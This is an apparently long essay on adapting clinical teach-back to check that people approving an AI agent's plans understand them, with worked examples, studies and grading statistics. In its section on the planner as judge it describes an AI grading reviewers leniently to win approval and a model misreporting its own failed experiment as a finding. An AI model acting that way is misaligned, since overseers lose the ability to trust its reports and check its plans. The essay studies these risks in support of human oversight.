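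Patients can quickly forget what they are taught. Rosa and colleagues describe a study that taught people to check their own pulse for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Straight after the lesson, 93% could name at least one symptom, but only 44.7% could three weeks later. Nearly all (94.7%) were still checking their pulse every day. Patients can evidently keep up the habit after forgetting the symptoms, and may then fail to connect an unusual feeling with their heart.

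Other patients know how to respond to symptoms but don't recognize when they have them. Awoke and Baptiste (2017) questioned 19 patients for *A Nurse-Led Heart Failure Education Program to Improve Knowledge and Self-Care*, an early report on their programme. Thirteen said they would be very likely to try a remedy, such as drinking less fluid or calling the doctor, if they had trouble breathing or swollen ankles. But 11 said they had not recognized their symptoms.

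Some patients understand their treatment and still don't follow it. In another study that Rosa and colleagues review, teach-back improved adherence, but motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, improved it more. Other patients depend on someone else. Only 31% of the patients in White's study had been managing daily activities independently before they came into hospital, so whoever cooked for them may often have needed to know about salt more than they did.

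Patients who understand and follow their heart failure instructions may still be readmitted. In White's study, 32 of the 41 readmissions were for something other than heart failure, and knowing about water pills could not have prevented most of those.

The effect of teach-back shrinks at each step between correcting a misunderstanding and preventing a readmission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teach-back corrects a serious misunderstanding in 12 of every 100 patients. Ten of them remember the correction, six act on it, and this prevents a readmission for one in five of those who act. That is 1.2 fewer readmissions per 100 patients. If 20% would otherwise have been readmitted, a trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and trials with 100 patients would nearly always miss it.

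The same reasoning casts doubt on very large effects. In the heart failure programme, readmission fell from 27.0% to 10.2%, or about 17 fewer readmissions per 100 patients. For better understanding alone to explain this, staff would have had to correct misunderstandings that would otherwise have put about 17 of every 100 patients back in hospital within a month. Most of the fall probably had other causes.

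Teach-back can also help without changing what the patient understands. Anna's mother already knew the instructions, but teach-back helped because the clinician learned that a lunchtime dose wouldn't work at school. Readmission is also an imperfect measure of poor outcomes. A patient who has learned her warning signs may return to the hospital sooner and be better off for it, and deaths at home aren't counted as readmissions.

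An effect on health is more plausible when fewer steps separate the lesson from the result. *Effect of Insulin Pen Training Using the Teach-Back Method on Diabetes Self-Management* reports that HbA1c dropped in older people three months after they learned to inject insulin properly. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the drop may have other causes, but the mechanism is simple. A patient who had been injecting incorrectly starts to get her full dose, and the insulin lowers her blood sugar whether or not she can explain why.

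## What a reviewer's restatement of an AI plan would reveal

An insulin pen works if the patient uses it correctly, even if he can't explain it. A reviewer, by contrast, only approves or refuses a plan that she won't carry out, and her decision is of little use if she hasn't understood the plan.

No published trial has tested teach-back as a step in approving an AI system's plan. A hypothetical example can still show what a restatement might reveal, and experiments on related problems suggest how realistic the example is.

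### A plan to move medication records

Suppose a hospital wants to move its medication records, which list every patient's prescriptions and allergies, from an old database to a new one. An AI agent writes a plan to do this on Saturday night. The hospital's database manager has to approve the plan, and she reads a two-page explanation of it. An answer key for the plan might have ten points.

| | What the reviewer needs to grasp | Her restatement |
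|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make an exact copy of every record in the new database | Wrong |
| Order of steps | Lock the old database, copy the records, compare the two databases, switch the wards over | Right |
| Dependency | Allergies must go in before prescriptions, because the new database checks each prescription against the patient's allergies only once, when it arrives | Missing |
| Assumption | Both databases record doses in the same units | Right |
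| Assumption | Every drug in the old database has a code in the new one | Right |
| Affected people | Ward staff must prescribe on paper from midnight until the switch at 4 a.m. | Right |
| Irreversible step | At 5 a.m. the agent deletes the old database | Missing |
| Fallback | If the new database fails after the switch, the agent puts the wards back on the old one | Right |
| Stopping condition | Stop and phone the reviewer if the comparison finds any difference | Right |
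| Stopping condition | Abandon the move if the copying hasn't finished by 3 a.m. | Right |

A colleague asks her to describe the plan in her own words, and she says:

"We're moving to the new database and clearing out duplicates and old entries as we go. It takes a full backup, locks the old system at midnight, copies everything across, compares the two, and switches the wards over at about four. Until then they write prescriptions on paper. It assumes the doses are in the same units and every drug has a code in the new system. If it's still copying at three, it gives up, and if the comparison finds any differences, it stops and rings me. If the new system fails after the switch, it puts the wards back on the old one."

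The reviewer has seven of the ten points right and sounds knowledgeable. Most listeners would probably let her approve the plan.

### What her mistakes reveal

She thinks the goal is to tidy the records, but the agent is supposed to copy them exactly. Her account isn't quite consistent, because a tidied database would always differ from the original and the agent would always stop. If the agent phoned on the night to say that 300 records were missing from the new database, she might tell it to carry on because she expected some to be removed.

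She doesn't mention that the allergies have to go in before the prescriptions. As with the man on warfarin who said nothing about painkillers, the listener can't tell whether she missed this or thought it was too minor to include. The difference would matter if the allergy file were damaged and the agent asked whether it could copy the prescriptions while somebody repaired it. A reviewer who didn't know about the dependency would see a harmless way to save an hour. One who did would say no, because the new database would then never flag a penicillin prescription for a patient allergic to penicillin.

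Her most dangerous omission is the deletion. She says the wards can be put back on the old database, but the deletion means that this is possible at half past four and no longer possible at half past five.

The reviewer's restatement includes a full backup that the plan doesn't provide for. She probably assumed there was one because careful people make a backup before a job like this. That assumption may also explain why she left out the deletion, which would hardly be worth mentioning if a backup existed. If her colleague corrects only the omission, she may reply that they can always restore the backup, and both will be satisfied. An answer key lists what a restatement must contain, so a listener who only ticks off its points won't notice a false claim that the reviewer has added.

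Her colleague could expose both mistakes with a single question about a decision, such as what she would do if a ward reported missing prescriptions at six on Sunday morning. She would say that she'd switch back to the old database or restore the backup, but neither would exist by then.

Reviewers probably leave out steps much more often than they invent them. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents watch an agent carry out office tasks, such as screening CVs, and then describe what it had done. When participants had only the chat window, they named 78% of the agent's major steps, and 95% of the steps they named were correct. When they could also look at a diagram of the steps, the figures were 94% and 98%.

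Missing dependencies were hard to notice even with the diagram. In one task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out the old ones, so it added every review. None of the five participants with only the chat window noticed, and only two of the six with the diagram did. A missing connection between two steps is easy to overlook because each step looks fine by itself.

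### How reviewing a plan differs from following instructions

A patient on warfarin needs to know when to take the tablets and when to call for help. He doesn't need to judge whether warfarin is the right drug, because his doctor has already done that. A reviewer does have to judge the plan, and she could restate all ten points perfectly without having any view on whether it is good.

Wu and colleagues' participants were much better at describing the agent's work than at judging it. With only the chat window, they named most of the steps and rated their own understanding at 3.9 out of 5, but they correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in only 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the diagram, they were correct in 15 of 23 (65%). The researchers had chosen only executions that contained an error, so the right answer was always that something had gone wrong. The diagram may have made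 participants better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. They were also reviewing finished work, whereas someone reviewing a plan has no results to check.

Participants who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who only looked at the agent's output were right in 1 of 10. One of them had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the task had worked. The participants who compared sources may simply have been more careful, but the result fits the idea that a reviewer has to do more with the steps than list them.

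A reviewer's restatement should therefore also cover why the plan ought to work and what would justify refusing it. The database manager might say locking the old database keeps the records from changing while the agent copies them, and the comparison catches copying errors before the wards depend on the new system. She might also say she would refuse the plan if nobody had checked the units first. If she knew about the deletion, she would probably refuse to approve it until the new database had run for a week. If she can't think of a reason to refuse, she would presumably have approved almost any plan.

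*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls an approval step a "checkpoint" if someone who understands nothing could pass it, and contrasts this with a comprehension requirement. It also notes that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. A careful reviewer may gain little from restating the plan, but without a restatement, other people will find it hard to tell her from a careless one.

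In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) draw on research on conversation, which holds that two people reach "common ground" only once they have evidence that they understood each other. They conclude that users need not only information from an agent but also a way to verify that they have understood its plans, preferably before it does anything irreversible. Both papers present arguments, not experiments, and neither shows that restating a plan would provide this verification.

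A patient who misunderstands her instructions can take the wrong dose. An agent, however, carries out an approved plan the same way whether or not the reviewer understands it, so a reviewer's misunderstanding does harm only if she would have refused the plan, changed it or stopped it partway had she understood it. The answer key should therefore include facts that could change her decision, such as the deletion, and leave out details that are unlikely to, such as whether the wards will switch at four or at half past.

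Reviewers may also be more overconfident than patients, because the illusion of explanatory depth is strongest for causes. Patients mostly restate procedures, while reviewers have to understand many causal points, such as why the allergies must go in first.

She can't count on discovering her mistake later, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Someone who inspected the new database on Monday might find every record intact and not realize that the old database was gone.

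### Checking a long plan

Ten points is a short list. Wu and colleagues analysed 10,803 publicly shared automation workflows and found a median of 17 steps and 12 connections between steps, not counting assumptions or stopping conditions. A full plan for moving a hospital's records could easily have 40 points.

A reviewer who has two minutes to restate 40 points will summarize them. Her omissions will mean very little, because a summary leaves most things out. Her colleague has to ask about particular points instead, and will only have time for some of them.

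Suppose she has misunderstood four of the 40 points, and her colleague asks about eight points chosen at random. The check misses every misunderstanding if all four are among the 32 points that don't come up. The chance that one of them is among those 32 is 32/40. If it is, the chance that the next one is too is 31/39, and so on:

32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 ≈ 0.39

The chance of asking about at least one of the four is therefore 1 − 0.39, or about 61%.

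That is only the chance of asking her about a point she has misunderstood. If she still gives an acceptable answer to such questions 30% of the time, the false-pass rate in the earlier example with patients, the chance of exposing at least one misunderstanding falls to about 46%.

The next table covers longer plans, assuming the reviewer always misunderstands a tenth of the points and her colleague always asks eight questions.

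| Points in the plan | Points misunderstood | Chance of asking about at least one of them | Misunderstood points not asked about, on average | Chance of asking about the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 2 | 65% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 40 | 4 | 61% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 58% | 9.2 | 8% |

As a plan grows from 20 points to 100, the chance of asking about at least one misunderstanding barely falls, but the number of misunderstandings the check misses rises steeply. The chance of asking about any particular point, such as the deletion, is inversely proportional to the plan's length. A hospital that judged its checks by how often they found a misunderstanding might wrongly conclude that they worked about as well for long plans as for short ones.

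A wrong answer about a long plan suggests that the reviewer has also misunderstood points nobody asked about. If she gets one of eight random questions about a 40-point plan wrong, the best guess is that she has misunderstood about five of the points. Correcting that one answer and letting her approve the plan would be a mistake. She should probably reread the explanation and answer a new set of questions.

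Asking more questions improves the odds only slowly. Her colleague would need to ask 21 to have a 95% chance of covering at least one of the four misunderstandings. It is better to always ask about irreversible steps and stopping conditions, since there are usually few of them and misunderstanding them can do serious harm. But if six of the 40 points are of this kind, only two questions remain for the other 34, and each of those points has just a 6% chance of coming up. It still makes sense to choose those two questions at random, so that the reviewer can't prepare only for the questions she expects.

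The hospital could also apply AHRQ's advice to "chunk and check" by splitting the plan into five stages of eight points and having the reviewer restate and approve each stage before the agent begins it. She would then cover all 40 points, but would have to be available through the night. She could also lose sight of dependencies between stages. If the allergies belong to one stage and the prescriptions to the next, she may approve each without noticing that the order matters.

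### What people know about work they did with AI

Several recent experiments have asked people about work they had just done with an AI system. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. The data didn't record who had left, so the participants or the agent had to construct a substitute for that information.

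The researchers then tested participants' recall of their own work with five questions, which covered the type of model, the stand-in, the variables the model used, whether the data on leaving were missing, and whether the model had a particular flaw. Participants with expertise in data science scored 51% on average and the rest scored 22%. The task instructions had stated that the data on leaving were missing, but three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices couldn't say so afterwards. The database manager could miss an assumption in the same way, even if the explanation stated it.

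Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero on the five short questions. Their colleagues could not have guessed this from the work alone. Understanding seemed to take time, since the higher-scoring group completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% in the lower-scoring group. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a study of 20 people from one company doing one task.

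People can be shown what an agent has done and still not understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent displayed each change for approval and summarized its work, but its users scored much lower than the chatbot's users on questions about their own code.

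Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested people's understanding of code by asking them to find errors in it rather than explain it. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program by themselves and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for errors the experimenter had planted in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster.

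Planted errors could also test whether a reviewer understands a plan. She has no technique to demonstrate, as a patient with an inhaler does in a show-back. But a colleague could give her a copy of the plan, altered so that the agent deletes the old database before comparing it with the new one, and ask her to find the error. She would find it harder to bluff than with a restatement, although nobody seems to have tried this with plans.

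### Making people explain code before they accept it

The closest test of teach-back itself involved novice programmers. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) randomly assigned 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses to three groups of 26 and had them build a course-scheduling website. One group worked without AI, and another could accept AI-written code freely. The third had to get past an "explanation gate", a window where they had to explain the causal logic of each new block of code and how it handled state updates (changes to the data behind the page). A second AI model marked their explanations from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again.

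Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, introduced a bug into each participant's website and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. Sixteen of the 26 participants in the gate group succeeded (62%), compared with six of those who had accepted code freely (23%) and 18 of those who had worked without AI (69%). The gate hardly affected the quality of the websites, which passed 89% of the tests with it and 92% without it. But the gate group took 65 minutes to build them, compared with 48 minutes for the free-use group.

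The difference in repairs is large, though with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The test was also favourable, because the bug was in how the website handled state updates, and the window had always asked participants to explain how the code did this. The result is a good argument for asking reviewers about the points that matter most. It is much weaker evidence that explaining some parts of a program or plan helps people understand the parts nobody asks about.

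The gate group had more time with the code and received guiding questions, either of which might have helped by itself. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption could have contributed separately from the explaining. The clinical trials in which teach-back patients spent longer with a nurse have the same problem.

Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to get past each gate, and 62% of the rejected explanations were tautologies that repeated the prompt or the names in the code. The database manager would be doing the same if she said that the comparison step compares the databases, which she could say after reading only the plan's headings.

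Participants had to eventually pass the check before they could add a block of AI-written code, but ten of the 26 still couldn't repair their website. They probably passed some of the checks without understanding the code. However, repairing code takes skill as well as understanding, and eight of the people who had written their own code also failed.

The gate took each participant about 14 minutes in total, over an average of 6.6 explanations. Each explanation took roughly two minutes, about as long as a teach-back in a clinic.

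*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes two recent industry measures that also require some effort from developers. One is a mode of Claude Code that leaves small pieces of a program for the developer to write. The other is a 90-day period in which Amazon required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems. These measures might improve understanding, but as the review describes them, neither requires the person who approves a change to explain it first.

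### Testing and correcting what people expect a robot to do

An experiment with robots came closer to the full loop of checking, correcting and checking again. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) taught people a simulated robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do in any situation. In one game, the robot delivers packages and loses points for every move and for crossing mud. If it takes two extra moves to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that crossing mud loses at least as many points as two moves. If it then crosses mud when the detour would take four extra moves, the viewer can infer that crossing mud loses no more points than four moves.

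One group of participants only watched demonstrations like these. A second group also had to predict the robot's route after each lesson, and saw the right answer if they were wrong. A third group did the same, but after a mistake they also saw another demonstration aimed at that mistake, then took more tests until they predicted correctly. Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's route in new settings. The researchers measured regret, the number of points the robot would have lost by taking the participant's route instead of the best one.

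Average regret was 0.42 in the group that only watched and 43% lower, at 0.24, in the group with the full loop. The group that got tests and answers but no further teaching averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two games.

This is better evidence for the loop than most of the clinical trials provide. The study had 204 participants, and the researchers matched the groups on the median number of demonstrations and tests, so extra teaching can't easily explain the result. Participants also had to apply what they had learned to new settings, so repeating a correction wasn't enough. But they predicted routes instead of explaining anything in words, which is more like a show-back than a teach-back. They also never had to approve or refuse what the robot was going to do.

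The three groups rated their own understanding about equally, even though one predicted the robot's behaviour much better than another. If Lee and colleagues had only asked participants whether they understood, they would have concluded that the loop made no difference.

### Correcting the reviewer's picture of the world

A reviewer may know every step of a plan and still misjudge it because she is wrong about the circumstances. Researchers in automated planning formalize this problem as model reconciliation. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe explanations as a way of bringing a person's mental model closer to the one the AI system used to make its plan. The system searches for corrections to the person's model that would make its plan optimal under the corrected model. The shortest such list is called a minimally complete explanation.

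Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with a simulated rescue robot in a damaged building in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). The robot knows which corridors rubble has blocked, but its human commander has an old map, so a sensible route can look like a pointless detour. An explanation consists of corrections to the commander's map.

In one experiment, 22 people with both maps explained the robot's routes to a teammate who had only the old one. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations, while the others mostly marked every difference between the maps. In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best available or merely workable. After asking for an explanation, they usually judged correctly.

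That second result is encouraging, but Chakraborti and colleagues don't report how well people judged the same routes without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. Participants would have lost 400 points for accepting a route the robot couldn't follow, but they saw no such routes, so they never faced a plan they should have refused outright.

The method also requires the system to have information about what the person believes. In these experiments, the researchers provided it by supplying both maps. A hospital has no map of what its database manager believes, but asking her to restate the plan is one way to find out. Her restatement shows that she thinks there is a backup when there isn't one.

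If her colleague corrects that belief, the plan should look worse to her, and she should refuse it until the agent agrees to keep the old database longer. A planner that used model reconciliation might never correct it, because the method selects corrections that make a plan acceptable, and her mistaken belief about the backup already makes this plan look acceptable to her.

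## Who can judge a reviewer's restatement

The database manager's colleague needed to know the plan already to catch her mistakes. Teach-back works in a clinic for the same reason: the nurse knows what the man should do if he misses a warfarin tablet, so she can tell at once whether his answer is right. But when an AI agent writes a plan, there may be no colleague who has read all of it.

### The answer-key problem

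A listener who hasn't read the plan can compare the restatement with the explanation instead, but this only shows whether the reviewer understood the explanation. If the explanation leaves out a step, the reviewer will too, and the listener will pass her. To find out whether she understands the plan, the listener needs an answer key based on the plan itself.

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and an AI agent plans to refund the extra charges. The shop's manager has to approve the plan. The agent will refund ten customers first. If any of those refunds fails, it will stop and ask the manager what to do. Otherwise it will refund everyone else. The agent assumes that two identical charges on the same day are always a mistake.

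No single source has everything the answer key needs. A simple program can list every payment in the agent's commands, including any that the explanation omits. The manager knows what she wants the refunds to achieve. But the assumption about identical charges may not appear in the commands, so either the planner has to state it or somebody has to work it out.

Even the planner can't fully predict what the agent will do. Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent in a changing environment can act differently each time it runs, even with the underlying model's randomness set to zero. If the payment service is down at the start, the agent might wait or try another service. An answer key can set limits on such choices but can't list them all.

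### Four possible judges

| Judge | Where its knowledge comes from | Cost | Interest in a pass | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Reading the plan and knowing the systems it affects | Minutes or hours of skilled time | May want to spare a colleague or finish the job | Fills gaps in the restatement from his own knowledge |
| The planner | Having written the plan | Almost nothing | Can't carry on without approval | Marks by its own mistaken beliefs |
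| A separate AI model | Whatever plan or answer key it receives | Little per restatement, but somebody has to test it first | None, unless its developers reward approvals | Passes fluent wording or fails unusual wording |
| A fixed answer key | The person or program that wrote it | Time to write one for each plan | None, though its author may have one | Misses whatever its author left out |

An expert who has read the plan closely enough to judge a restatement could usually have approved or refused the plan himself. Asking another reviewer to restate it makes sense if she has authority or knowledge that he lacks. For example, an engineer can follow the refund commands, but the manager is responsible for the money and may know that some customers really do buy the same thing twice in a day.

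Experts also differ in how strictly they mark. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) cites an analysis that found large differences between raters using a rubric for practical clinical examinations. An expert who hears "it tests the payments first" may assume the manager knows that the test covers ten customers, because the expert knows it.

A fixed answer key, written before the review, stops the judge from adjusting the standard to suit the answer he has just heard. But the key has to change whenever the planner revises the plan, and a person or an AI model still has to decide whether the manager's words match each point in it.

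### The planner as judge of its own plan

The planner is the cheapest judge, and it can answer questions about the plan at any hour. It also has the clearest conflict of interest, which matters even if it doesn't want anything in a human sense. If its developers trained it by rewarding finished tasks, and it can't finish a task without approval, marking restatements generously would have helped it earn rewards.

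Developers have already used people's understanding, or a simulation of it, as a training reward. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes NoteAid-Chatbot, a small language model trained on simulated hospital discharges, with rewards based on how well the simulated patients understood. This rewards clear explanations, but it could also reward giving patients the answers. If a chatbot also graded the patients' answers, it could increase its reward by grading more leniently.

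An honest planner may still be a bad judge of the points it has wrong. According to the slides for *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025), stronger models are better judges overall, but their accuracy drops more when they are wrong themselves. If the planner wrongly treats all identical charges as mistakes, it may fail a manager who correctly says that some are real purchases, and give her the wrong answer.

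A model can also misinterpret its own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of models on the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch used tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, so its results are only indirect evidence about how well a model would mark a restatement.

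Language models acting as judges also tend to favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse. Self-preference applies only partly to restatements, because the judge checks one account against a key rather than choosing between its own work and somebody else's. The bias matters more if the planner uses its own explanation as the key, because it might mark the manager down for departing from its wording. It matters most if she objects to the plan and suggests a better one.

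An AI judge may also prefer AI-written work because it is better, rather than out of bias. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge each preferred AI-written reviews of research papers in the large majority of cases.

Self-preference also seems to depend on how clear the right answer is. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether four models would resist corrections to their own drafts. A checking program had confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the correction fixed it. The models showed little or no bias towards their own text. This suggests that a planner would mark restatements more fairly by checking for definite points, such as "the agent refunds ten customers first", than by forming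 a general impression of the reviewer's understanding.

### Fluent answers and unusual ones

A separate AI model has no plan of its own to defend, but it can still judge a restatement by its wording instead of its meaning. Suppose one manager restates the refund plan as "a staged refund process with appropriate validation and safeguards before full rollout". Another says, "It tries ten people, and if one goes wrong, nobody else gets a penny until it's asked me." A poor judge could pass the first answer because it sounds professional, even though it would fit almost any plan. The same judge could fail the second, which is correct and specific, because it shares few words with an answer key that reads "halt after the pilot batch on any payment failure".

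Experiments on other tasks suggest that both errors are realistic. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when content quality was controlled. Style evidently affected the result, so a manager who had a chatbot write her restatement might do better than one who used her own words, even though she would have learned less. Asking her to answer aloud makes it harder to rely on a chatbot.

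Models can be too strict as well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often judged correct code as failing to meet its requirements, and did worse when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and suggest corrections. Code differs from a spoken restatement, but a judge told to look for faults could easily report some in a correct answer.

A reviewer whose restatement is wrongly rejected loses only a couple of minutes. The greater danger is that reviewers would learn what the judge accepts. If restatements in plain language kept failing and phrases from the explanation kept passing, reviewers would soon repeat the explanation, and the check would become a read-back.

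### Machine marking in programming courses

In education, the closest equivalent to judging a restatement is marking an "explain in plain English" question, where a student reads a short piece of code and describes what it does. If the code goes through a list and keeps the largest number found so far, a good answer is "it finds the largest number in the list".

Teachers have little time to mark such answers, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a simple early system by Fowler and colleagues that graded answers by the words they contained, ignoring word order. It did roughly as well as typical human graders, but could only mark an answer right or wrong. It would work poorly on restatements of plans, because it couldn't distinguish "compare, then delete" from "delete, then compare". It also needed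 a large set of human-marked answers for every question, which won't exist for a plan that one person reviews once.

*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) describes another method, devised by Smith and Zilles. A language model writes new code from the student's description, and tests written by the instructor check whether the new code behaves like the original. An unusual description can pass if it leads to the right program. The method can also work with descriptions in several languages, which helps students whose English is weak.

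But a student can pass by translating the code line by line without understanding what it is for. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) therefore proposes asking for a function name instead of a description. A name like "find_largest" is too short to describe each line. Similarly, a reviewer could list a plan's steps without being able to say briefly what they achieve.

Smith and Zilles' method could in principle work for plans. An AI model would write a plan from the manager's restatement, then run that plan and the original on a copy of the shop's records. If she had forgotten the trial with ten customers, the rebuilt plan might refund everyone at once, and the two runs would have different results. However, a capable model might add a trial run because it is good practice, which would hide her omission.

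Most newer systems ask a language model to mark the answer, with very uneven results. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), models marked 1,200 student answers, and a structured rubric brought every model closer to the human markers. The models agreed most with the human markers at the lowest of four levels of cognitive difficulty. By contrast, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, found no linear correlation between AI and human marks on 79 programming submissions (r = −0.18). The AI system gave an average mark of 60, while the human markers gave an average of 81.

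Two markers can give the same spread of marks and disagree completely about who deserves which. The similarly shaped distributions of AI and human marks therefore don't establish Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the AI and the humans still ranked the work similarly by quality. Their system marked code, so the result is also weaker evidence about explanations.

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, found that the models were about as strict as the teaching assistants on easy questions, but most were significantly more generous on difficult ones. A pass on a difficult point is already weaker evidence of understanding, and generous grading weakens it further.

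### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on an AI judge, a company could have it mark restatements that an expert has also marked. Suppose both mark the same 200, each passes 80% of them, and they agree on 85%.

| | AI judge passes | AI judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 145 | 15 |
| Expert fails | 15 | 25 |

An agreement of 85% sounds good, but much of it could be luck. If each judge passed 80% of restatements at random, they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% without listening to a word. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

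κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that passed everybody would agree with this expert 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

In the Linux examinations, the best model reached a very high weighted kappa of 0.886. Weighted kappa counts near misses, such as two marks half a point apart, as partial agreement, so it suits marks on a scale better than it suits pass-or-fail decisions.

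Kappa doesn't show whether a judge errs by passing bad restatements or by failing good ones. In the table, the AI judge passed 15 of the 40 restatements that the expert failed (38%), and for an irreversible step those are the mistakes that matter. A stricter AI judge that failed all 40, along with 30 that the expert passed, would also agree with the expert on 85%, with a kappa of 0.63, but would pass no bad restatements. A lenient one that passed everything the expert passed, along with 30 of the 40 that the expert failed, would agree just as often, with a kappa of 0.35. A company should therefore look at the share of bad restatements that a judge passes as well as at kappa.

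Agreement between two AI judges is much less reassuring than agreement with an expert. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found that models agreed closely with one another about programming assignments but had limited agreement with teachers. The teachers may have considered what students were trying to do, or the models may have had poor instructions. Either way, checking one model against another would have made the marks look more reliable than they were.

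### AI systems that run teach-back with patients

Most of the evidence from health care does not address whether AI can judge restatements. Thakkar and colleagues propose software that would run teach-back with dental patients, score the meaning of their answers and keep a record for later audit. They describe the approach as ready to use but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and comes from outside dentistry. They also note that the dental studies they reviewed had no structured way to score comprehension, so there is no established standard to test such software against.

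CallSphere already advertises a voice agent that phones patients after discharge and has them restate each instruction in their own words before it moves on. The company aims for 100% of patients to restate the instruction correctly. This is the vendor's own description, and a system that keeps asking until every patient passes will reach 100% even if it can't tell whether they understand.

In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 180 hospital patients to a control group or to AI-assisted education in a synthetic copy of either a physician's voice or the patient's own. Immediately after the teaching, the control group averaged 73.2 on the main score, compared with 86.7 for the physician's voice and 92.5 for the patient's own. Patients who heard their own voice also remembered more before discharge.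 These results suggest that the AI-assisted teaching worked, but an AI that teaches well may not be good at judging who has understood.

Researchers have studied the output of health chatbots far more often than what patients understand from it. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 14 studies of chatbots meant to support communication with patients, 11 of which evaluated the chatbots' output. Some replies that raters found more empathetic were also further from the scientific consensus and more likely to cause harm. Patients might enjoy a teach-back with such a chatbot and still end it with a mistaken understanding.

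### Who is at fault when a restatement fails

Clinicians treat a failed restatement as a failure of their own explanation, and rephrase it before asking again. The same rule would require a planner to change its explanation. If the manager thinks that the agent will refund everyone at once, repeating "staged rollout" won't help. The planner could say that ten named customers will get their money on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, then ask what happens if one of Monday's payments fails. The shop should also record the failure. If several managers misunderstand the same point in similar plans, the planner's developers can fix how it explains that point.

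The answer key should stay the same while the planner changes the explanation. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a pass would be to drop the difficult point from both the explanation and the key. If the planner can't make a point clear after several attempts, it could propose a simpler plan, such as one that holds all refunds for a day so that the manager can cancel them. The shop would then need a new key, and the manager would have to restate the new plan from the beginning.

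The rule fits reviewers less well than patients because patients have no professional duty to understand their treatment, while a manager who approves payments is responsible for knowing what she approves. A bad explanation may excuse her for failing the check, but she is still responsible if she approves the plan anyway.

The clinical rule also depends on the explainer being right about the facts. When a patient and a nurse disagree about warfarin, the nurse can nearly always correct the patient safely. But when a manager's restatement differs from the plan, the planner may have misunderstood what she wanted. Bansal and colleagues argue that checks should run in both directions, so that the user can also verify that the agent understood her goals. Suppose the manager says customers will also get their delivery charges back, but the plan leaves those out. Somebody should check the shop's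 policy before the planner explains again, because a clearer explanation might just persuade her to approve the wrong refunds.

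## What a correct restatement cannot detect

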